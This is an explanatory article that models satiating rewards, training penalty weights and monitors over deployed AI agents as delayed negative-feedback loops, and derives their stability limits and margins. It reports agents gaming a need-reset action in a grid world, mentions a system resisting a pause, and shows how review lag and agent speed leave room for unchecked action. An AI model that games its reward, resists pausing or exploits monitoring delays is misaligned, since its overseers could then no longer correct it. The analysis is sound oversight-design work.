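# Stability of satiating rewards and oversight when feedback lags behind the agent

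## Rewards and oversight as feedback loops

An agent rewarded for gathering something will tend to keep gathering it for as long as the reward lasts. Its designers can make it stop at a sensible point in two broad ways. They can write satiety into the reward, so that each further unit adds less to the total and eventually reduces it, much as food stops appealing to a person who has eaten enough. Or they can give a monitor or a human reviewer outside the agent the power to take away permissions as violations rise. Either way, a measurement of what the agent has done so far changes what it does next in a way that counteracts the trend. Engineers call this negative feedback and study it in control theory. A well-known weakness of negative feedback is that a correction based on an old measurement can make things worse.

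### Reward, policy and training

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its current state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each available action in every state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over a whole run, which is how Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal. A well-trained agent will therefore pass up a small reward now if doing so leads to a larger one later.

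The designer normally fixes the reward function before training starts, and there is little theory about where it should come from. The reward shapes behaviour during training, so once a developer deploys an agent with a frozen policy, changing the reward doesn't affect its behaviour unless the policy takes the changing quantity as an input. For example, an agent whose policy receives its current hunger level can act on it immediately, whereas a developer would have to retrain an agent without that input.

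### The parts of a loop

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines feedback as a situation in which two or more changing systems influence each other, so that nobody can work out the behaviour of one without considering the other. A thermostat and the room it heats are an example. The room's temperature is the regulated level, and the 18°C on the dial is the set point. The thermostat turns the furnace on when the temperature drops below 18°C and off when the room has warmed up. This feedback is negative because the correction opposes the error. A thermostat wired backwards would increase the error by heating a room that was already hot.

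How well this works also depends on the loop's gain and delay. Gain is how strongly the loop corrects for a given error. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies mid-twentieth-century control theory to AI agents, gives the textbook form, in which the correction equals the gain multiplied by the gap between the reference value and the measured output. When a room is one degree too cold, a heater with high gain runs harder than one with low gain. (A household thermostat is cruder, since it only switches the heat on or off.) Delay is the time between a change in the regulated level and the first effect of the response to it. In a heating system, the furnace needs time to heat up and the warm air needs time to reach the sensor.

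In *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows explains that a room with its thermostat set to 18°C settles slightly below that temperature, because heat keeps leaking out while the furnace catches up. People cope by setting the dial a little high. More generally, she writes that the information in a feedback loop "can only affect future behavior", since whatever produced the reading has already happened. This hardly matters in a house, because a room changes temperature slowly compared with the time the thermostat takes to respond. Åström and Murray's other examples, the governor that holds a steam engine at a constant speed and the hormones that hold blood glucose near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres, also work well most of the time. But Åström and Murray warn that feedback can also create instability, causing oscillations or even runaway behaviour in a system that had neither before.

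### Millidge's proposal

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed wrapping an agent's reward in a loop of this kind. Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, assumes an agent that always maximises one fixed function. Millidge shares the common worry that this function will never be exactly right, and that a small error that is harmless under mild optimisation can do a lot of harm under strong optimisation. For example, a fixed reward for eating is a good stand-in for health while food is scarce, but an animal with that reward and an unlimited supply of food will eat until it dies.

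Real animals mostly avoid this, because hunger falls as they eat and food becomes unpleasant once they are full. Millidge suggested copying the mechanism. The designer keeps the base reward, but earning it lowers the reward for earning more, which turns negative if the agent continues far enough. An agent with several goals like this would eventually do better by switching to another one, so it would have no reason to drive any single goal to an extreme.

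The proposal requires tuning the thresholds and the slope so that the penalties take effect before the agent has gone far off course. The penalties must be timely as well as strong enough, and delay can make them arrive too late. Evolution did not always get this tuning right. Millidge notes that people do not drink harmful amounts of water, yet many overeat now that rich food is cheap and plentiful.

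Millidge points out in a footnote that a satiating reward looks like a reward function that keeps changing, but can always be rewritten as a fixed function of the state of the world and the agent's internal need. Food has a high value in the state "food here, very hungry" and a negative value in the state "food here, full". The need depends on what the agent has done before, so the fixed function depends on the agent's whole history, which can make it hard to compute with. Millidge concludes that the safety, if there is any, comes from the negative feedback and not from the reward being "dynamic". That seems right. It also follows that an agent that maximises the rewritten function over the long run can plan around its own satiety. It can store food while full because it will be hungry later, whereas an agent that only reacts to its present need would not.

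A satiating reward also depends on measuring the need accurately. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agent received reward for relieving three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to grasp things and to open doors. The total relief in an episode was capped because an agent cannot relieve more need than it has. Metoyer then added an action that simply reset the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without that action and in 2 of 80 with it.

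On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route that finished the task earned more than any behaviour that did not, so the reward did not favour this behaviour. The learning algorithm did not find these routes, but in one set of runs a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to restore task completion every time. The needs in this experiment updated at every step, so delay was not the cause. The result shows that a feedback loop regulates its reading, and that it regulates what the reading is meant to measure only if the agent has no easier way to change the reading.

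### One diagram, three cases

The agent's actions change the regulated level, and a sensor measures that level. The regulator, meaning whatever does the measuring and responding, compares the reading with the set point and changes the agent's reward or its freedom to act. This changes the agent's actions, which closes the loop. Each step can take time, and the total delay is the sum of those times.

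**A satiety signal inside the reward.** In this loop, a measure of an internal need determines how much the next unit of a resource is worth. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes the version that biologists use. An animal's drive measures how far its internal state is from a set point, and anything that reduces the drive counts as reward. A meal is rewarding to a hungry animal, but at or beyond the set point the same meal moves the animal away from its optimum, so the reward is negative. The lag occurs between gathering the resource and the resulting change in the measured need. For example, an animal swallows food well before the food changes its blood. A program that computes the need inside a simulation, as Metoyer's does, can avoid this lag. The lag returns when the need represents something in the outside world that is measured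 by a slow sensor or recorded in a nightly log.

**A penalty weight that adjusts during training.** Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to be quick but to average no more than one collision per hundred trips. The training objective can be the reward for speed minus the collision rate times a penalty weight, which is called a Lagrange multiplier in constrained optimisation. A rule raises the weight when the average collision rate over a batch of recent trips is above the limit and lowers it when the rate is below. This feedback loop has two delays. The robot has to complete the trips before there is an average to measure, and after the weight changes, the policy may need many rounds of training before the robot drives any differently. The loop also ends when training does, unless the developer keeps adjusting the weight and the policy afterwards.

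**A monitor or reviewer over a deployed agent.** This loop measures violations, or signs of them, and changes what the agent may do. The reviewer can revoke a permission, pause a session or require approval for each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows users shifting from checking actions beforehand to correcting them afterwards as they gain experience. By default, the coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before every action, so it cannot run ahead of the check. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

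How much an agent can do before such a correction depends on how long it works unattended. Anthropic put the median turn, the time between the agent starting work and stopping, at about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. A long turn delays correction if the user looks only at the end, though a user who is watching can step in at any moment. Automated review can also lag behind the agent. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion and passes suspicious cases to people. If an agent takes a bad action early in a long session, the delay includes the rest of the session, up to 30 minutes before the review, and the time a person takes to investigate.

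Millidge has since extended the idea to the developers themselves. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) treats keeping an AI system aligned through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which it repeatedly improves itself, as one large control loop. Evaluations and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, are the sensors, and developers make corrections by retraining or directly editing the model. Millidge names delay as one of the main open difficulties, since a long enough delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable. He proposes pausing the system after each round until the tests are done, which someone steering a rocket cannot do. If the pause holds, the system takes no actions while the reading is out of date. The argument assumes the system is already aligned enough not to resist the pause, so pausing helps most when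 the loop has been working up to that point.

### A reading that is five minutes old

Delayed feedback can make an agent overshoot its set point. Consider an agent that starts with nothing, gathers ten units a minute, and stops when the reading of its store reaches 100. The reading is always five minutes old. After ten minutes the agent has 100 units, but the reading is only 50, so it continues. The reading reaches 100 at minute 15, and the agent stops with 150 units.

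The extra 50 units are the overshoot, the amount by which the level passes the set point before the correction takes hold. The level rises by ten units a minute during the five-minute delay, so it overshoots even though the sensor accurately measures the past level, the set point is right, and the agent obeys the signal at once.

Now suppose the reward turns negative above the set point, so the agent does better by throwing units away, which it also does at ten a minute. It still acts only on the reading.

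| Minute | Units in store | Reading | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 | keeps gathering |
| 15 | 150 | 100 | starts discarding |
| 20 | 100 | 150 | keeps discarding |
| 25 | 50 | 100 | starts gathering |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | keeps gathering |
| 35 | 150 | 100 | starts discarding |

Adding the stronger penalty turned a single overshoot into a permanent oscillation, with the store now swinging between 50 and 150 every twenty minutes. Control engineers call a sustained oscillation of bounded size a limit cycle. The reading's error is largest each time the store passes through 100, where the agent ought to stop.

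The size of the swing depends on the agent's exposure, which is how much it does during the delay. With the same five-minute delay, an agent that gathers 100 units a minute stops at 600 instead of 150. Speeding up the agent has much the same effect on the loop as slowing down its regulator. But an agent that kept count of what it had gathered since the last reading could stop at 100 despite the delay.

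The agent in this example also goes at full speed until it stops, and a gentler response can shrink the swings or remove them. Meadows describes a car dealer who tries to keep ten days' worth of sales on the lot. Sales rise by 10% and stay there. The dealer averages sales over five days before believing the change, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. Stock falls, so the dealer orders more. Stock keeps falling because nothing has arrived yet, so the dealer orders more again. When the cars all arrive, the dealer cuts orders too far, and stock goes up and down for weeks.

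Reacting faster does not reduce the swings in Meadows's simulation. Averaging over two days instead of five changes little, and if anything makes the swings slightly worse. Making up shortfalls over two days instead of three makes the swings much worse. Meadows calls this second change a shorter response delay, though it is closer to what control engineers call a higher gain, because the dealer now corrects more of the same error with each order. When the dealer spreads the correction over six days, the swings mostly die out, even though the factory still takes five days to deliver.

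## How much delay a loop can bear

The car dealer's stock settled when each order made up a sixth of the shortfall instead of a third, even though the factory took just as long to deliver. A loop can therefore stay stable despite a late signal if it corrects gently enough. For the simplest kind of loop, stability depends only on the gain multiplied by the delay, and the exact limit is known.

### The delayed-correction equation

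Let e(t) be the deviation at time t, meaning the regulated level minus the set point. Suppose the agent moves the level back towards the set point at a speed proportional to the deviation. If its reading is up to date, then

e′(t) = −k e(t)

where e′(t) is the rate at which the deviation changes and k is the gain. With a gain of 0.2 per minute, an agent holding 10 units too many discards 2 units a minute at first and slows down as the excess shrinks. However large k is, the store never falls past the set point.

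If the reading is T minutes old, the equation becomes

e′(t) = −k e(t − T)

The excess can now be gone while the reading still shows 10 units, so the agent keeps discarding. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) explains that the level moves too fast near the set point because its speed depends on where it used to be. Engineers also use this equation as a rough model of internet congestion, where the signal that a link is overloaded reaches a computer only after it has sent more data.

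If the deviation has been steady for a while when the agent starts to correct it, kT is the fraction of that deviation the agent removes before it sees any effect. The reading doesn't change during the first delay, so the agent corrects at a constant rate. At kT = 0.2, it has removed a fifth of the deviation by the end of that delay. At kT = 1, it has removed all of it and is still correcting at the same rate. The shape of the response depends on k and T only through their product, because measuring time in delays instead of minutes leaves only kT in the equation.

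| kT | What the deviation does |
|---|---|
| up to 1/e, about 0.37 | returns to zero without crossing it, if it was steady beforehand |
| between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57 | crosses zero again and again, in swings that shrink |
| exactly π/2 | can swing for ever at the same size |
| above π/2 | swings more and more widely |

(The e in 1/e is the constant, about 2.718, not the deviation.) *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) adds that in the second range every solution oscillates except the one that stays at zero.

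The dealer fits this pattern fairly well. Once the averaged sales have caught up with the new demand, only the corrections still change the stock, and they arrive five days late. If the dealer makes up a third of the shortfall each day, kT is 5/3, or 1.67, just past the limit. Correcting over two days gives 2.5, and over six days 0.83. These values fit Meadows's results, where the swings mostly died out only with the six-day correction. The match can't be exact, because a dealer orders once a day and can't order fewer than zero cars.

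### Where 1/e and π/2 come from

The usual way to solve such an equation is to guess that the deviation has the form exp(λt), which is 2.718 raised to the power λt, and then find which values of λ work. The rate of change of exp(λt) is λ exp(λt). The right-hand side becomes −k exp(λt) exp(−λT). Dividing both sides by exp(λt) leaves

λ = −k exp(−λT)

The solutions can be complex numbers, λ = a + ib. The real part a is the rate at which the deviation grows, or shrinks if a is negative. The imaginary part b is the speed of the oscillation; if b = 0, there is none. Without a delay, the only solution is λ = −k, but a delay produces infinitely many. The deviation is then a weighted sum of the corresponding exponentials. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives this sum in full. The term with the largest a eventually dominates, so the loop is stable when every a is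 negative.

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, gets both thresholds from here with elementary mathematics, having found them stated in the literature without derivations. Take the lower one first. A deviation that dies away without oscillating has λ = −r for some positive r, so r = k exp(rT). Multiplying both sides by T exp(−rT) gives

rT exp(−rT) = kT

The function x exp(−x) rises from zero to a maximum of 1/e at x = 1 and then falls. So if kT is larger than 1/e, no such r exists and the deviation has to oscillate.

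When kT = 1/e, the deviation decays at a rate of 1/T, which Wang shows is the fastest smooth decay possible. With a five-minute delay, the deviation shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every five minutes. Raising the gain further makes the first correction quicker, but the swings that follow take longer to die away. The same condition has appeared in studies of chasing in houseflies and tiger beetles.

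At the upper threshold the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks, so a = 0 and λ = iω for some positive ω. Writing the exponential as a cosine and a sine turns the equation into

iω = −k cos(ωT) + ik sin(ωT)

The left side has no real part, so cos(ωT) must be zero, which first happens at ωT = π/2. The sine is then 1, so ω = k and therefore kT = π/2. One full oscillation lasts 2π/ω = 4T.

Substituting e(t) = sin(kt) confirms this. The deviation changes at the rate k cos(kt). A quarter of a cycle earlier, the deviation was −cos(kt), and multiplying that by −k also gives k cos(kt). So a correction that arrives a quarter of a cycle late keeps the oscillation going.

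*Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto, 2026) gives a more physical reason for the period. The level turns around when the agent's reading crosses the set point, which happens a time T after the level itself crosses it. The level therefore takes T to go from the set point to a peak, and a symmetrical cycle has four stretches of that length, so the period is 4T.

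Steady oscillation is therefore possible at kT = π/2, but we still need to show that growth can't start at a smaller value. Suppose a solution grows, so that a is positive. Then the size of λ, which is k exp(−aT), is smaller than k, and so b is too. Since a equals −k exp(−aT) cos(bT), the cosine must be negative, which requires bT to be above π/2. Because k is larger than b, kT must also be above π/2. Conversely, *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) analyzes the same equation in a model of a population facing delayed punishment, and proves that a becomes positive as soon as the delay passes the threshold.

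Frank ran the loop with k = 5, for which the limit is a delay of 0.314. With a delay of 0.25, the level swung around the set point and settled, but at 0.33 the swings grew.

### A stable run and an unstable one

Suppose the agent in the earlier store example gathers or discards in proportion to the error it sees, instead of always working at full speed. The set point is still 100 and the reading is still five minutes old. The store has stood at 90 for some time when the agent starts. The table shows the store's level over time for gains of 0.2 per minute (kT = 1) and 0.4 per minute (kT = 2).

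| Minute | Store, kT = 1 | Store, kT = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 110.0 |
| 10 | 105.0 | 110.0 |
| 15 | 101.7 | 83.3 |
| 20 | 97.9 | 90.0 |
| 25 | 98.4 | 126.0 |
| 30 | 100.6 | 107.8 |
| 35 | 101.0 | 61.4 |
| 40 | 100.0 | 98.4 |

With the lower gain, the agent gathers 2 units a minute and reaches 100 after five minutes. Its reading still shows 90 at that moment, so it keeps gathering and the store peaks at 105. The store then dips to 97.6 and rises to 101.1, with each swing a little under half the size of the one before. This loop has a gain margin of 1.57, meaning that k could rise by that factor before the swings stopped shrinking.

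With the higher gain, the agent reaches 100 in half the time and the store peaks at 115 between minutes 5 and 10. The next extremes are about 79, 129 and 60, each swing nearly 40% larger than the last. Some readings look fine, such as 98.4 at minute 40, but only because the store is passing quickly through the set point. Before minute 75 the equation puts the store below zero, which is impossible, so something the equation leaves out must be controlling the store by then.

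### Counting the delay in actions

Many agents act in separate steps, and it's then more natural to count the delay in actions. Let e(n) be the deviation before action n, and suppose each action corrects a fraction k of the deviation that the agent's reading showed d actions ago:

e(n+1) = e(n) − k e(n − d)

The gain k is now per action. If d = 0, the agent sees the result of each action before it takes the next.

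Here the natural guess is zⁿ, which gives z^(d+1) − z^d + k = 0. The deviation dies away if every solution z is less than 1 in size, because the powers of such a number shrink towards zero. Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, prove this for a more general equation and credit Levin and May with the exact limit for this one. The loop is stable when

0 < k < 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

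The limit follows from the same kind of argument as before. At the boundary, z lies on the unit circle at some angle ω. The equation rearranges to z^d (1 − z) = k, and the distance from z to 1 is 2 sin(ω/2), so k = 2 sin(ω/2). Because k is a positive real number, the angles on the left must also cancel, which first happens at ω = π/(2d + 1). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, completes the proof by showing that solutions on the circle always move outwards as the gain increases, so an unstable loop doesn't become stable again at a higher gain.

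To avoid oscillation altogether, k must be no larger than d^d/(d+1)^(d+1) when d is 1 or more, a limit that Berezansky and Braverman (2009) quote in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*. With no delay, the limit is 1.

| Actions before a correction returns (d) | Largest k without oscillation | Stability limit for k | Length of one swing at the limit, in actions |
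|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.149 | 42 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0156 | 402 |

With no delay, the agent sees each result before acting again, so it can correct the whole error in one action (k = 1). If it corrects one and a half times the error (k = 1.5), it still settles, because each overshoot is half the size of the one before. At k = 2, it stops settling and jumps back and forth between two equally wrong levels.

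When feedback lags by one action, correcting the whole error produces a permanent oscillation. A store that starts at 90 with a set point of 100 goes 90, 90, 100, 110, 110, 100, 90, 90 and so on. To avoid oscillation, the agent can correct at most a quarter of the error it sees.

When feedback lags by ten actions, each action can correct about 15% of the error shown by the reading before the loop becomes unstable, or 3.5% if the designer wants no oscillation. A rule that corrects a fifth of the error with each action is therefore unstable at this delay, even though it sounds cautious.

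When feedback lags by a hundred actions, the limits on k fall to about 1.6% and 0.4%. An agent with k just above 1.6% would take about 400 actions to complete one swing. A designer who watched only the first hundred actions would see a steady approach to the set point and then an overshoot, with no sign yet that the swings would grow.

For large d, the stability limit is close to π/(2d + 1), so if ten times as many actions occur before feedback arrives, each action can safely correct only about a tenth as much. An agent that starts acting ten times as fast while its reviewer takes just as long therefore can't safely correct any more per hour than before, because the delay in hours sets the limit. If the designer doesn't lower the gain per action, a loop that was stable can become unstable even though the rule and the reviewer haven't changed.

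Real delays also vary, as when a review queue is longer on some days than on others. Berezansky and Braverman cite a result that if the delay changes from action to action but never exceeds d, the loop is stable whenever k(d + 1) is below 3/2 + 1/(2d + 2). With d = 10, that allows a gain of 0.140, compared with 0.149 for a fixed delay. Unpredictable delays therefore lower the allowed gain only slightly, but the designer must know the longest delay that can occur, not just the average, to have this guarantee.

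### A hard cutoff

All of this assumes that the correction gets weaker as the reading approaches the set point. Many rules instead turn the reward on below some level and off above it, or revoke one of the agent's permissions once a count passes a threshold.

Suppose the level rises at rate c while the reading is below the set point and falls at rate f while the reading is above it. Start from the moment the level passes the set point on the way up. The reading takes another T to get there, and meanwhile the level keeps rising, so it overshoots by cT. It then falls, and takes cT/f to get back to the set point. Again the reading is T behind, so the level carries on down to fT below. The climb back takes fT/c. Adding up the four stretches gives the length of the cycle:

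T(2 + c/f + f/c)

When the two rates are equal, this comes to 4T, the twenty-minute cycle in the earlier example. Unequal rates make the cycle longer. Suppose the agent gathers eleven units a minute when the reward is on and only stops gathering when it is off, while ordinary use takes one unit a minute throughout. The store then rises by ten units a minute and falls by one. With the same five-minute delay, it swings between 95 and 150, and each cycle takes about an hour. Its average is 122.5, above the set point of 100, even though every part of the loop works as designed. If nothing draws the store down, f is zero, so the store overshoots once and does not cycle.

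A proportional loop tolerates some delay before it oscillates, but a hard cutoff oscillates with any delay because neither of its two settings holds the level steady. The level is still moving when it reaches the set point, and it keeps going past it until the delayed reading registers the crossing. Halving the delay halves both the size and the period of the oscillation.

Gain and delay explain this too. *Strong delayed negative feedback* treats the cutoff as the limit of a smooth S-shaped response that is made steeper and steeper. The steepness of the S near the set point is the gain. As the gain grows without bound, the delay at which the product of gain and delay reaches π/2 shrinks to zero.

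With no delay, an idealised cutoff can hold the level at the set point by switching infinitely fast, which engineers call a sliding mode. Fridman, Shustin and Fridman, in *Steady modes in the relay control systems with time delay*, show that delay makes this impossible and that the level instead settles into an oscillation of constant frequency. *Steady Modes in Relay Systems with Delay* shows that the oscillation remains under an outside push that varies with time and with the level, as long as the push is always weaker than the correction.

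The formula simplifies by assuming constant rates. *Response of an oscillatory delay differential equation to a periodic stimulus* (2018) uses a level that changes more slowly as it nears a ceiling or a floor, as a heated room warms more slowly when it loses more heat through the walls. The overshoot is the height of the ceiling above the set point multiplied by 1 − exp(−T), where T is the delay in units that suit the system. For a short delay, this is nearly the same as cT. For a long delay, the overshoot levels off because the system can't go above the ceiling.

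### Past the limit

People use the word "unstable" for several things that a designer should keep apart. A loop can overshoot and still be stable. The store with kT = 1 went 5 units over and then settled. Damped oscillation is also stable, because each overshoot is smaller than the last. Whether an overshoot matters depends on what the units are, and a stable loop can still be unacceptable if one unit too many does permanent damage.

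For any kT above π/2, the linear equation predicts unbounded growth, in which each swing is larger than the last. In a limit cycle, the swings settle at a particular size and return to it after a small push. The steady swings at exactly kT = π/2 are not a limit cycle, because their size depends entirely on the size of the initial deviation.

Real loops past the threshold usually end up in a limit cycle, because real corrections can't grow forever. If the agent with kT = 2 has a top speed of ten units a minute, the cap has no effect while the swings are small, and they grow as before. Once they are large enough, the agent spends part of each cycle at top speed, where it responds less strongly than it would without the cap. Its effective gain falls as the swings get bigger, and they stop growing roughly when the effective gain times the delay falls to π/2. By a rough calculation, this agent's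 swings stop growing at 35 to 40 units either side of 100. The cap also prevents the store from passing the set point by more than the top speed times the delay, which is 50 units, the same bound as for the hard cutoff.

Noronha and colleagues use this balance to estimate the size of the swings in their model of roots, where the correction depends on the sine of the root's angle from vertical. At kT = 2, their simplest formula gives swings of about 78 degrees either side of vertical. They also tried three other responses: one that levels off, one that keeps rising ever more slowly, and one that rises and then fades. All three gave limit cycles with a period of about 4T. With the sine response and a very high gain, the motion became chaotic.

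They compared the predicted period with the growth of real plants. Roots of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, grow in waves across a flat sheet of agar. A root senses within about a minute that it is tilted, but takes around two hours to set up the hormone difference that bends it back. If this delay causes the waves, each wave should take about four times as long, or eight hours, and its length should be the distance the root grows in that time. The measured lengths agreed with this estimate, which supports the fourfold rule. However, the growth speed and the delay are also estimates, and other researchers think twisting of the root plays a large part in the waves.

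In some systems, lengthening the delay eventually stops making the swings bigger. *Amplitude bounds for biochemical oscillators* (2017) studies a quantity that decays on its own while a delayed, bounded signal replenishes it, and finds that the oscillation levels off at a fixed size as the delay grows. Without the decay, there is no such limit, and the overshoot under a hard cutoff keeps growing in proportion to the delay.

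The argument also depends on the correction growing more slowly than the deviation. If a penalty rises with the square of the violation, the effective gain increases with the size of the swing. A loop that settles after a small disturbance can then swing more and more widely after a large one, until it meets some harder limit. A designer who makes penalties steeper for serious violations may be creating this problem if the penalties arrive late.

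A limit cycle can also be too large for the system to survive. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew small four-rotor drones with deliberately damaged propellers. At around 30% blade damage, one model's rotor speeds consistently went into rapid, unstable oscillations, and the drone flew upwards out of control. In demanding conditions this sometimes happened at 15%. Delay was only part of the cause, since damage also adds vibration and corrupts the sensor readings, and the filters that clean up those readings add more delay. The rotors' top speed limited the size of the oscillations, but the drone still went out of control.

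## Gain margins, and the difference between a slow regulator and a late one

Van Beers and colleagues flew a drone with 10% blade damage that followed almost the same path as an undamaged one, although it was closer to losing control. A loop can be stable and still have little room for a faster agent or a slower sensor. Engineers measure that room with margins, which are how much one property of the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. Margins also help distinguish a slow regulator, which corrects gently, from a late one, which corrects using old information.

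### Sending a wave around the loop

Suppose an agent keeps the space used on a shared disk near a set point. It reads a usage report that is T hours old and deletes or restores files at a rate of k times the deviation in the report. The deviation e therefore follows the delayed equation from before, e′(t) = −k e(t − T).

Now someone swaps the real report for a made-up one, in which the deviation rises and falls as a smooth wave, sin(ωt). Here ω is the speed of the wave in radians per hour, and a full cycle is 2π radians, or 360 degrees. The agent responds to the made-up report, so the real deviation becomes

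(k/ω) cos(ωt − ωT)

This is a wave of the same frequency, k/ω times as large and shifted in time. If it matches the made-up wave exactly, the swing will sustain itself once the person reconnects the real report.

Harry Nyquist, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a general stability test on this idea in 1932. Negative feedback reverses the sign of an error, so a correction with no lag cancels the error. But if the correction arrives half a cycle late, the error has changed sign by then, and the correction reinforces it.

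In the disk example, the delay supplies only a quarter of a cycle. The other quarter comes from the disk, because the space used keeps falling for as long as the agent deletes files. It reaches its lowest point when deletion stops, a quarter of a cycle after deletion was fastest. The two quarters add up to half a cycle when ωT = π/2, and at that speed the returning wave is 2kT/π times as large as the original. If this ratio is below 1, the swing shrinks with each trip around the loop, and if it is above 1, the swing grows. (More complicated loops can have several such speeds, and Nyquist's full test covers those too.)

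### The margins of the basic loop

The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the returning wave is as large as the original. For the basic loop it is

π/(2kT)

The phase margin is the extra lag, as a fraction of a cycle, that the loop can bear. To find it, take the wave that returns at its original size, which here has ω = k. Its total lag is π/2 from the disk plus kT from the delay. That falls short of half a cycle, π, by

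π/2 − kT

The delay margin converts this into time. As Mirkin, in *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10*, explains, a delay adds lag in proportion to the speed of the wave, so the same delay takes up more of a fast cycle than of a slow one. For a loop with only one wave that returns at its original size, the delay margin is the phase margin divided by the speed of that wave. Dividing by k gives

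π/(2k) − T

Suppose k = 0.5 per hour and T = 1 hour. The gain could rise by a factor of 3.14, or the report could be 2.14 hours older, before the loop became unstable. The table compares this case with those where the gain or the delay doubles.

| Gain k, per hour | Delay T, hours | Gain margin | Phase margin | Delay margin, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.14 | 61° | 2.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 33° | 0.57 |
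| 0.5 | 2 | 1.57 | 33° | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2 | unstable | unstable | unstable |

The loop stays stable if either the gain or the delay doubles, but becomes unstable if both do. Each margin is calculated with everything else held fixed. This matters for oversight because an agent that does more per hour may also lengthen the queue for review.

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, give a more extreme example. Their loop stays stable if its gain doubles or falls to a quarter, and it has a phase margin of 45 degrees, yet a small change in gain and lag together destabilises it. They warn that automated tuning can produce such loops because it can improve both margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes. They also define a lower gain margin, because some loops become unstable when the correction is too weak. The disk has no such limit, but an agent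 whose violations grew unless checked would have one.

Mirkin's rule of thumb is a gain margin of about 2 to 4 and a phase margin of 45 to 60 degrees. In the basic loop, 45 degrees corresponds to kT = 0.79 and 60 degrees to kT = 0.52. A cautious engineer would therefore set kT between a third and a half of its theoretical limit of 1.57.

Calculating a margin requires a model of the loop, and nobody has a good model of most agents. Van Beers and colleagues tested a warning sign that needs no model. A loop near its stability limit recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. They measured this resemblance, the lag-1 autocorrelation, in the rotor speeds of 247 drone flights. When they compared typical values from a damaged and an undamaged drone picked at random, the damaged drone's value was higher 59% of the time at 10% damage and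 76% at 15%, where chance would give 50%. A rise in autocorrelation can show that a margin has shrunk, but not how much is left, and detecting a rise requires a record of normal behaviour. If the loop was already close to instability when that record began, the warning may come too late.

### Three meanings of "faster than its regulator"

People often worry that an AI system will be faster than whatever regulates it. "Faster" can mean at least three things here, and each affects the feedback loop differently.

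**The agent does more per hour.** Suppose each clean-up action removes a fixed fraction of the reported excess. An agent that takes twice as many actions an hour has twice the gain, so the longest delay at which the loop stays stable, π/(2k), halves from 3.14 hours to 1.57. The delay margin falls by a larger proportion, from 2.14 hours to 0.57, because the loop still has its existing hour of delay. Mirkin compares two loops with the same phase margin, one a hundred times faster than the other. The slower loop becomes unstable at an added delay of 23.6 time units and the faster one at 0.236. The gain doesn't rise if the agent only splits the same work into smaller steps, or if the extra actions don't affect the regulated level.

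**The agent adapts sooner to a changed reward.** When a regulator raises a penalty, the agent may need time to change its behaviour, for example because it has to retrain. Faster adaptation reduces the lag in the loop, which usually makes the loop easier to regulate.

**The regulator's information is older.** The review queue may grow, or the logs may arrive later, while the agent works exactly as before. Either change raises T and leaves k unchanged. The problem is in the regulator, so making the agent adapt faster would not fix it.

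### A slow regulator can be stable

A slow regulator sees the current level but changes its correction gradually. Suppose a monitor tracks how far an agent's hourly violations exceed the permitted rate, and raises the strictness of its rules for as long as there is an excess. Let e(t) be the excess and p(t) the strictness, measured by how many violations an hour it eventually prevents. D is the excess with no strictness at all. Then

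p′(t) = k e(t)

R e′(t) = D − p(t) − e(t)

The first equation is integral control, since the strictness depends on the sum of all past excess. In the second, the agent moves gradually towards the behaviour that the current strictness produces. R is the agent's time constant, the time it takes to cover about 63% of the distance if the strictness stays fixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that the usual rule for adjusting a penalty weight in training is also a pure integral controller.

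Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives R e″ + e′ + k e = 0. Trying exp(λt) as before leads to Rλ² + λ + k = 0, so

λ = (−1 ± √(1 − 4kR)) / (2R)

If 4kR is at most 1, the square root is less than 1 and both solutions are negative. If 4kR is more than 1, the square root is imaginary and both solutions have real part −1/(2R), which is negative. The loop is therefore stable for every positive k and R. It overshoots only when kR is above 1/4, assuming the violations were steady when the monitor started.

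The next table uses k = 0.5 per hour and varies the time constant. Its last column gives the delay in the monitor's readings at which the loop would become unstable.

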